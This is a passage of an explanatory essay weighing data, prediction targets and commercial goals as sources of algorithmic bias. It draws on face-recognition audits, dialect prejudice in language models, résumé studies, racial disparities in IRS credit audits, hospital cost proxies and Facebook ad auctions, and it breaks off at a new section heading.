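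Having too few cases from a group causes a different kind of error. Suppose the model can tell the groups apart, but individual values scatter around the group averages of 10 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5. The typical error in an estimated average is 5/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 900 majority cases it is 0.17, and with 100 minority cases it is 0.5, three times as large. Collecting more data can fix this, since another 800 minority cases would make the two errors equal.

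### Gender Shades and the audits that followed

The best-known evidence for the data-centred view comes from a study that Gebru co-wrote two years before she told LeCun that dataset bias was not the whole story. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft and IBM sold two of them, and the Chinese company Face++ sold the third. The usual test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin types, and the three darkest types counted as "darker". In the spring of 2017 the programs made these errors:

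| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but over 60% of each program's errors. Skin colour alone can't explain this, since Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Picture quality can't fully explain it either. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the high-quality portraits included people of many skin types. All of the errors Microsoft's program made on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

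A company that relied on the usual test sets could easily have missed the problem. In one of them, a US government collection called IJB-A, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If IBM's program had kept its error rate for each group on that mix, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

None of the three companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could measure which groups had more errors but could only infer why. They suggested that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training pictures. They also cited earlier research in which face recognition systems from Western countries did better on Western faces and systems from Asian countries did better on Asian ones, as one would expect if the training pictures were responsible.

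Microsoft, Face++ and IBM all released new versions within seven months of the audit. When Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies hadn't received the test portraits, so they probably hadn't tuned their programs to them. The new test also included Amazon, whose program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos, whose program misclassified 23%. The first audit had tested neither company.

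The speed of the improvement supports the data-centred view, but it doesn't show that new data alone was responsible, because the companies may have changed their models at the same time. Some of them did look for new pictures. IBM built a dataset partly from Bollywood films, according to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, and Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for five-dollar gift cards.

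The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, tests programs that recognise whose face is in a picture, which is a different task from guessing whether a face is male or female. *FRTE Demographics* contains NIST's newest comparison of groups, from March 2025. NIST distinguishes two kinds of error. In a false match, the program mistakes two people for the same person. NIST sets each program to make this error for 3 pairs in 100,000 overall, then measures how far the rate varies with age, sex and region of birth. The rate can vary even when the photographs are excellent, and NIST names too few training pictures of a group as one possible cause. In a missed match, the program fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for instance on whether the lighting suits dark skin or the camera tilts to suit a very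 tall or short person. A larger training set addresses bad lighting only indirectly.

Error rates for face recognition programs have roughly halved every two years in some tests, but many programs still do worse on women, Black people and East Asian people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). The Federation, a policy research group, treats unbalanced training data as one cause among several. It adds that nobody yet knows which features of people's appearance account for the remaining gaps. That makes it hard to decide what to balance in a dataset.

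### Dialect prejudice in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned to write from web text full of people's opinions. Some of the judgements they make have no right answer, unlike classifying a face in a photograph. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models judge people less favourably because of their dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

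The researchers adapted an experiment from the study of speech, in which listeners judge the character of speakers who use different dialects. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with versions in standard American English. One tweet might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and its pair "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the model associates it twice as strongly with the dialect. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of unpaired tweets gave similar results.

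Across twelve versions of five language models, the adjectives the models associated with African American English were more negative than those Americans had chosen for Black people in any survey since 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Texts in other dialects and texts with random errors did not produce the same effect, so a general bias against unusual spelling doesn't fully explain it.

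When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, most of them gave flattering answers, partly because of how companies train them. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers, often using people's ratings of its replies. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models openly applied to Black people rose from 0.2 to 1.0, while those they attached to the dialect stayed close to −1. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice.

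Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, including parodies of Black speech. They argue that developers know about open racism and remove it, but don't filter out contempt for a dialect. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't retrain a model on cleaner text to see whether the prejudice would disappear. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways too.

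Training data are skewed partly by the filters that developers choose, as well as by what is on the web. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes research by Deas and colleagues, who found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. The automatic filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality text discard a disproportionate share of text in this dialect. The paper also cites a study that found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, often gave such text lower scores.

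### Résumés that differ only in a name

In an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in the United States, distinctively Black names lowered the chance that an employer would get in touch by 2.1 percentage points. If language models simply absorbed employers' habits, they would favour White applicants too. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models a similar test. They wrote pairs of applications identical except for the name, and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for 24,024 pairs.

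GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.1 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, much as the human employers had. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

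Gao and colleagues suggest that pre-training text gave the early model its preference for White applicants and that post-training then pushed later models past neutral. They didn't compare the same models before and after post-training, which would have tested this. Their account of a change between generations also depends on a single old model. Still, other audits have found the newer pattern. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's evaluation of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT picked up the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields, so the direction of the bias may depend on how the employer words the task.

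Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men when models estimated salaries from résumés. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women of six ethnic groups, and gave them to five models. Every model estimated between 1.0% and 2.8% more for the male versions, whether it was playing an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The male versions also used different words, such as "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models still estimated more for the male version as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did as a senior recruiter. Differences by race were less consistent.

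These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can pick women for interview more readily and still predict that they will earn less. The interview question is about what an employer should do, and post-training may have taught the models that favouring men looks bad. The salary question is closer to a question about what actually happens. Women do earn less on average, and a model may answer from accurate records of an unequal past. Neither study tests this explanation. A 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks suggests that such judgements are hard to steer. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job, and the models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

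The audits leave open how to define bias that comes from data. The examples and ratings used in post-training are also training data, so defenders of the data-centred view can say that new data corrected the old. Critics who focus on a system's goals can answer that somebody first decided what the raters should reward.

### The case for correcting the data

The data-centred argument assumes that models learn what their data contain, that people can inspect data, and that algorithms are easier to correct than people. Economists have made the best case for the last assumption. In 2004 Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names. In 2019 Mullainathan helped to uncover racial bias in hospital software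 that treated patients' costs as a sign of how ill they were, and he compared the two projects in the New York Times. Detecting the employers' bias had taken a long undercover operation, while detecting the software's bias took statistical work on existing records. Engineers can also rewrite biased software, but there is no dependable way to change how a manager makes decisions.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that discrimination can be easier for a court to detect in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. A manager accused of discrimination can offer a respectable reason that no court can check, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, a court can examine what it predicts, which details it uses and which records it learned from, and can run it again with one detail changed. For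 this to work, the paper argues, the law must make companies keep this material and open it to examination.

The evidence largely supports the claim that biased algorithms are easier to correct than biased people. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 hiring experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial discrimination and little change over time, while Face++ closed most of its gap in about half a year. But the data are only one place to correct an algorithm. In Mullainathan's own example, the researchers' remedy for the hospital software was to change what it predicted. Companies may also leave a fault uncorrected. Amazon's program still failed on almost a third of darker-skinned women six months after newspapers had reported the same fault in its competitors' products.

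Training data is harder to inspect than it sounds. Gao and colleagues could question each model tens of thousands of times, but they were examining its answers and did not need to see its training data. Companies seldom reveal their training sets, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that collections of millions of web pictures are hard to audit even for their owners. *Bias in the Machine?*, a paper on AI ethics, summarises the computer scientist Sara Hooker's point that engineers must also know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. That knowledge and those labels are often missing. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* notes that some countries refuse to collect data on race at all. It also describes how IBM released a varied set of labelled faces in 2018 to help researchers check for bias. The pictures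 came from Flickr, and IBM withdrew the set after facing a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law for using people's faces without proper consent.

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Hooker argues mainly against the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects its dataset. She notes, for example, that the length of training and a privacy technique can each lower accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data.

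The averaging example shows how the length of training can affect bias. Suppose the model keeps a separate prediction for each group and starts both at 15, midway between the majority's true value of 10 and the minority's of 20. Training moves each prediction towards its true value in steps, and the majority's moves faster because that group supplies 90% of the cases. With a typical step size, each step removes 90% of the majority's remaining error and 10% of the minority's. After five steps, the majority's prediction is 10.00 and the minority's is 17.05, still almost 3 too low. After fifty, both are practically exact. An engineer who stops after five steps to save computing time harms only the minority, even though the data and loss function are the same.

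Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. Suppose engineers add noise of about 200 to each group's total before calculating its average. The average then shifts by about 0.2 for a group of 900 people and about 2 for a group of 100.

Both examples are consistent with the data-centred view, because the design only magnifies a skew already in the data. If the groups were the same size, stopping early or adding noise would hurt them equally. But other designs can fit one group worse than another even when the data is balanced. Suppose the risk of a disease rises steadily with a blood reading in one group, while in another it is high at both very low and very high readings. A model that can only draw straight lines, even a separate line for each group, will fit the first group well and the second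 badly, however many records of each it has.

Data and design can both contribute to bias, and Hooker argues that changing the design can be less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data. Experiments on blurred faces by Laszkiewicz and colleagues support her claim in one case. Posterior sampling, which chooses an answer by a different rule than PULSE, changed fewer people's apparent race after training on the mostly white set than PULSE did after training on the balanced one.

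## Bias that comes from what a system is told to predict

Suppose a tax office has time to audit only one of two people. The first claimed $3,000 too much in tax credits and got everything else right. The second claimed $1,000 too much in credits and also left out business income, which put her another $6,000 short. An office that ranks people by overclaimed credits would audit the first person, while one that ranks them by total unpaid tax would audit the second, who is $7,000 short. Both offices have the same accurate files, so cleaning the files or collecting more of them would change neither decision.

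If one group more often overclaims credits and another more often leaves out income, the choice of ranking also determines which group faces more audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in the United States. It is the best evidence so far that changing the target variable can reverse a racial gap while the data stay the same.

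### Audits of low-paid workers

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), pays out benefits as well as collecting taxes. The largest is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of workers on low and moderate incomes. If the credit is worth more than the tax a worker owes, the IRS pays the worker the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 to a worker without children and up to $6,143 to one with three or more. A child counts only if related to the taxpayer and living with them for more than half the year. These rules are complicated, and by official estimates about a quarter of the money is paid in error.

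At least 40% of the IRS's audits of individuals are of returns claiming this credit. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high rate to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. Nearly all these audits are letters asking for documents. About two-thirds arrive before the IRS has paid the refund, which it then holds back, and anyone who doesn't reply generally loses the credit. In 2014 a program called the Dependent Database picked about three-quarters of the audited returns. It gives each return a risk score and selects the highest-scoring ones without human review. It doesn't use the taxpayer's race, which the IRS doesn't record.

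### Measuring a gap without records of race

The researchers, some of whom worked for the IRS or the Treasury, had 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the results of about 780,000 ordinary audits. Ordinary audits can't show how much people underpay in general, because the IRS chooses returns it already suspects. The team therefore added nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS picked taxpayers at random and checked their returns almost line by line.

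They then estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. If 12% of taxpayers are Black, the odds that a given taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88. Suppose his first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, his surname twice as common, and his neighbourhood four times as common. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 gives 288 to 88, or a probability of 77%. This assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is probably untrue. But the results hardly changed when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

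A 77% probability that someone is Black doesn't establish that they are, so the team calculated the gap in two ways that err in opposite directions. For example, the IRS might audit 1.4% of residents in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black and 0.8% in one of equal size that is 20% Black.

- Weighting counts each resident of the mostly Black neighbourhood as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer. The audit rate for Black taxpayers comes out at 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.28%, against 0.92% for others. This assumes that neighbours face the same risk whatever their race. If the IRS audits Black residents more than their neighbours, the estimated gap is too small.
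- Linear regression looks for a pair of racial audit rates that would produce both neighbourhood totals. They are 1.6% and 0.6%, because 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.4 and 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.8. This assumes that race explains the whole difference between the neighbourhoods. If people of every race face more audits in the mostly Black one, perhaps because it is poorer, the estimated gap is too large.

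When both errors occur, the true gap lies between the two estimates, here 0.36 and 1.0 percentage points. To check for the errors, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records in which people had stated their race. They found both errors, and data from six other states gave similar results.

By these methods, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the lower estimate was 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others. In The Independent's account of the same finding, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the credit and faced 43%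 of the audits concerning it. The researchers attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap to unequal audit rates among claimants, although other ways of splitting the gap gave figures from 32% to 83%.

### Changing the target

Black claimants tended to underpay by more than other claimants, except at the very top of the range. But the IRS also audited them more often than others who had underpaid by the same amount, so larger underpayments can't fully explain the difference in audit rates.

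Elzayn and colleagues then asked whom the IRS would have audited if it had been looking for something else. They used the claimants in the random audits, whose true tax bills were known, to stand in for the whole population. They ranked these claimants in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45%, the IRS's actual audit rate. Two rankings used the true amounts, which no tax agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, trained on largely the same information that the IRS has.

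| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Whichever way the researchers ranked by credits, Black claimants faced more audits. Whichever way they ranked by total underpayment, Black claimants faced fewer.

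As in the opening example, the reason is that a credit has a maximum value, so nobody can overclaim it by more than a few thousand dollars, but a person can leave out any amount of income. Among the returns with the largest true overclaims of credits, 80% included a child who didn't qualify and 27% understated business income. Among those with the largest total underpayments, the figures were 27% and 86%. Black claimants listed a child who didn't qualify more often than other claimants did (27% against 16%). The researchers suggest that the rules contribute to this. A man who lives with his partner and helps support her child often can't claim the child unless the couple marry, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. By contrast, very large amounts of missing business income were about four times as common among other claimants.

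The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so the simulations only approximate them, but they come close. Ranking by predicted overclaims gave a gap of 1.75 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in practice. Public documents also describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits.

Changing the target doesn't produce equal audit rates either. If the IRS ranked claimants by predicted total underpayment, it would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Someone who wants equal rates should object to that as well. Defenders of this target can reply that the IRS would be auditing people who owe more. The average return chosen this way was underpaid by about $10,200, compared with $6,000 for returns chosen by predicted overclaims.

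### What the prediction model added

Even if the IRS knew every overclaimed credit exactly, the choice of target would create a gap of 1.08 percentage points. Relying on the model's predictions instead widens the gap to 1.75 points, an increase of about 60%. Among claimants whom a perfect ranking would not have selected, the model selected 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of the others.

Incomplete records may explain some of this. The IRS checks claimed children against birth records, which more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black. Supporters of the data-centred view can reasonably attribute this part of the harm to the data. The researchers also have some evidence that leaving certain details out of the model would narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy.

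Another weakness is in what the model learns to predict. In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Dependent Database. Its scoring model predicts whether an audit will end in a "change" to the return. If a taxpayer never answers the letter, the IRS withholds the refund and records a change, just as it does when it proves an error. Each year from 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the program's audits ended because the taxpayer didn't reply. The IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A model trained on these results may therefore learn to predict not only who breaks the rules but also, in part, who won't reply because they have moved or can't understand the letter.

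IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest that many of the people who didn't reply would have qualified for the credit. They also estimated that counting a missing reply as an error overstates wrongdoing about equally for Black taxpayers and others. If they are right, this label adds little to the racial gap, though some eligible people still lose their refunds because of it.

### The price of a different target

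Missing business income is harder to investigate than a wrongly claimed child. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, while an audit of any other claimant costs about $23. In the simulations, ranking by total underpayment instead of credits raised the share of $370 audits from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33, but it would also uncover roughly $4,200 more in unpaid tax, which seems well worth the extra $312.

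Thomas Hertz, an IRS researcher and co-author of the study, doubts that the agency could get this return. Shaw quotes him in *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study* as pointing out that the revenue estimates come from the random audits, which take about 18 hours each. A typical audit of the credit takes about an hour and a half and covers only a few questions, so it would uncover much less. Elzayn and colleagues repeated the calculation using the hours spent on the long audits, and the gains still exceeded the costs. But they accept that the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants with its existing staff.

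Hertz's objection means the IRS couldn't simply replace one model with another and change nothing else, but it doesn't overturn the finding about race. The researchers also simulated what would happen if the IRS changed its target but audited no more businesses than it does now. This selected more Black claimants than the simulation without that limit, but the racial gap was still smaller than the real one.

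### What the IRS has done since

In September 2023, the head of the IRS told Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the study's general findings (Werfel, 2023). He promised fewer audits of credits, a change in how the risk score uses information about where children live, and trials of two new ways to choose returns to audit. He also suggested that dishonest tax preparers contribute to the gap by filing false claims for vulnerable clients. A subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity could not verify that explanation from the figures the IRS supplied (*Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee*, 2024).

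The IRS quickly made the promised cut. It began 183,607 audits of the credit in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 the next, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). Halving the number of audits spares many Black claimants, but it doesn't by itself change how much more likely they are than other claimants to be audited. That depends on how the IRS chooses returns, which was the subject of the trials. One trial keeps the old target and compares a machine-learning model with the Dependent Database at finding people who don't qualify for credits. The other looks for claimants with doubtful business expenses, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues proposed, and does the audits by post to keep costs down. In May 2025 TIGTA reported that neither trial had produced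 results and that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap.

By then the work had lost its political backing. In January 2025 the Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave, which probably stalled efforts to correct the bias, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025). CFO Brew reports that the IRS's audit and collection staff also shrank by about 36%, from 27,217 people to 17,517 by January 2026. GAO still lists all six of its recommendations as open, including one to report separately on audits that ended because nobody replied, although the latest IRS responses it shows are from January 2025.

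Recent figures suggest that the IRS is moving away from the audits that a broader target would require. The extra tax it proposed after in-person audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount from audits by mail rose in 2025, according to the tax news site Taxgirl (2026). Audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers (Hood, 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*). None of these figures measures the racial gap. The IRS also faces new pressure to keep watching credits, because the share of refundable credits paid in error rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*).

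### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Mullainathan et al., 2019) reports that the software, which affected millions of people, treated patients' costs as a sign of how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had poorer access to care, so they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

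The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a new target that combined health with cost. They measured bias as how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than White patients with the same score. The new target cut that number by 84%, and the company didn't have to collect a fairer sample of patients.

Since then researchers have looked for the same fault elsewhere. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, cite work on courts, child welfare and hiring. They call the fault label bias. A recorded quantity is a biased substitute for the real one if the relation between the two differs from group to group. For a record that results from the real quantity, as medical costs result from illness, they write the condition for an unbiased substitute as

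Y₁ ⊥ A | Y,

where Y is the real quantity, Y₁ is the recorded one and A is the group. The formula means that for people with the same Y, knowing their group gives no further information about Y₁. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but hospitals spend $10,000 on each member of one and $7,000 on each member of the other. Anyone who knows a patient's group can then tell what the patient cost, even though all of them are equally ill, so cost is a biased substitute for illness.

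Improving a model's accuracy can make this kind of bias worse. If the two groups are the same size and the model can't tell them apart, its best prediction is $8,500 for everyone, and equally ill patients get equal scores. If engineers then let it use group membership, it correctly predicts $10,000 for the first group and $7,000 for the second, which puts the second group behind the first in the queue. Telling groups apart can remove an error that falls on a minority when the model predicts the right quantity, but it can create this harm when the quantity is wrong. A test of accuracy won't reveal the problem, because it uses the same costs as the training did. In the real case, too, the software predicted costs well for both groups.

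### Is a bad label a fault of the data or of the goal?

Writers who agree about what went wrong in the hospital case still classify it differently. Mhasawade and colleagues describe label bias as a property of the data, while Obermeyer and colleagues blame the choice of a convenient proxy.

There is a good case for calling this bias a data fault, because labels are part of the training data. If a label relates to reality differently in different groups, the records are skewed, much like those of a factory that watches some workers more closely than others. Predicting cost would also do no harm in a country whose hospitals spent the same on equally ill people, so the target can't be the only cause. A new target also usually needs different data. The health software could switch to predicting illness only because somebody had recorded patients' illnesses. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate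 a different tax target only because the IRS had carried out nearly 72,000 random audits. An agency with only the results of narrow credit audits couldn't have trained a model to predict total underpayment.

The argument that the goal is at fault starts from the accuracy of the records. The hospitals did spend those sums, so an engineer told to correct the data would find no mistakes. One way to tell a fault in the goal from a fault in the data is to ask whether an exact record of the same quantity would remove the harm, and the tax simulations come close to testing this. When the researchers ranked claimants by the true amount of every overclaimed credit, Black claimants still faced nearly twice as many audits as others. When they ranked the same people by total underpayment, the gap reversed. The country with equal hospital spending would have different records because its hospitals were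 different.

For medical costs and tax credits, the second answer seems better, mainly because it points to the repair that works. But the test depends on how people describe the quantity being predicted. Some audits, for example, ended because the taxpayer didn't reply. If the label means "the IRS changed this return", it is accurate for those audits, and the fault lies in choosing to predict it. If it means "this person broke the rules", it is wrong for every eligible person who never answered, and the fault lies in the data. Both descriptions are natural, and the classification matters little in practice here because the IRS needs to find out how many of those people were eligible either way.

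The more important difference between the two cases is whether the target was a proxy. The health program was supposed to help people who were ill, so cost was a proxy for illness, and a better target served the program's own purpose. The IRS could say that overclaimed credits aren't a proxy for anything, because Congress wants fewer payments made in error and the model is designed to find those payments. If so, the IRS didn't make a technical mistake, and its critics have to argue that it should have a different goal, as critics of profit-seeking companies often do.

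### Why choosing a target is a policy decision

Elzayn and colleagues divide the choice of whom to audit into a prediction about which taxpayers have underreported and a policy decision about which kinds of underreporting to pursue. Data can improve the prediction, but they can't show whether a dollar of overclaimed credit deserves more attention than a dollar of unpaid tax on unreported income, when the Treasury loses a dollar in both cases.

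The IRS has respectable reasons to concentrate on credits. The audits are cheap, federal law requires agencies to measure and report payments made in error, and money that hasn't been paid out doesn't have to be recovered. But a frozen refund does the most damage to people with the least money, and the prospect of an audit may discourage eligible workers from claiming at all. The IRS might also reasonably want, for example, to deter evasion or leave honest taxpayers alone. People who accept all these facts can still disagree about how to weigh them, as Barocas and Selbst said they would about what makes a "good" employee.

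Often nobody deliberately makes the policy decision about what a system should predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. The team and its colleagues negotiated over what to predict, but seldom considered ethical questions explicitly. Something similar seems to have happened at the IRS. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity reports that the agency's budget fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2021. Senior staff who could handle complicated audits left faster than those who handled simple ones, so the share of audits that fell on poorer people grew without anyone intending it. The committee adds that outside pressure over wrongly paid credits influenced how officials set up the algorithms. Congress controls the budget and the rules for claiming a child, but Elzayn and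 colleagues point out that it doesn't require the IRS to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

One piece of evidence suggests that the choice of target sometimes matters less than this. The IRS division that handles credits plans its audits with a tool that can optimize for different goals, such as the most revenue or the shortest audits. Officials told GAO that these goals tend to produce similar plans, and GAO inferred that the IRS might be able to consider fairness between groups without giving up revenue. But the division mostly audits credits, so its planners are comparing ways to do work that others have already chosen for them.

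IRS officials also told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whoever they are. To apply that principle, the IRS must first decide what counts as noncompliance. Counting only overclaimed credits would rank someone who overclaimed $3,000 as less compliant than someone who overclaimed nothing but left more tax unpaid, while counting all unpaid tax would reverse that order.

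## Harm that comes from commercial goals

The IRS makes no profit from its audits, so its critics had to argue about public priorities. A company that sells advertising has the narrower aim of making a profit, and a system that serves this aim efficiently can treat groups unequally even if all its records are accurate. Researchers know most about this from online advertising, because anyone can buy an ad and see roughly who receives it.

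### How an auction decides who sees an advertisement

Whenever a Facebook user reaches a spot with room for an advertisement, Meta, which owns Facebook, runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

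The bid is what the advertiser offers for a click, and the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will click. The quality score is a rating of the ad's picture and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf.

Suppose a careers website bids 20 cents a click, and Meta correctly predicts that 0.13% of men and 0.17% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, its bid is worth 26 cents per thousand views by men and 34 cents per thousand views by women. A clothes shop whose female customers spend more bids the equivalent of 20 cents per thousand views by men and 40 cents per thousand views by women. The careers website wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, even though women are more interested in it, nobody prefers men, and none of the data is wrong. If it bid 25 cents a click, a thousand views by women would be worth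 42.5 cents, and it would win the auctions for women too.

The click rates come from *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), in which Lambrecht and Tucker tested a Facebook ad offering "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths) in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to adults of both sexes. At first they offered at most 20 cents a click, then raised the limit in 29 mostly rich countries. Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men saw it 45% more often than women.

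Lambrecht and Tucker checked three explanations for the gap. Women's behavior didn't explain it, because they used Facebook no less than men and clicked on the ad more often (0.167% of views against 0.131%). The algorithm also didn't appear to have picked up local prejudice about women's work, since the gap had no clear relation to women's education, employment or legal equality in a country. That check is limited because the equality index covered only 42 countries, and the researchers grouped countries without data with the low scorers. The remaining explanation was price. In separate data, advertisers paid more to reach women than men, especially at the ages where the gap was largest. An online retailer's records suggested why, since women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something.

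Price is a plausible explanation, but Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see what rival advertisers were bidding. The price difference on Facebook was only a tiny fraction of a cent, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, though that can be enough to lose an auction. In the magazine's figures for other platforms, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021), Google showed the ad 38,000 times to men and 29,000 times to women, but Twitter showed it more often to women (66,000 times against 52,000), at a higher price per view. The Twitter figures contradict the paper, which says that men received more views on every platform.

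Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out the numbers by buying one campaign for men and another for women, but the platform rejected the ad because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at only one sex.

### Separating price from prediction

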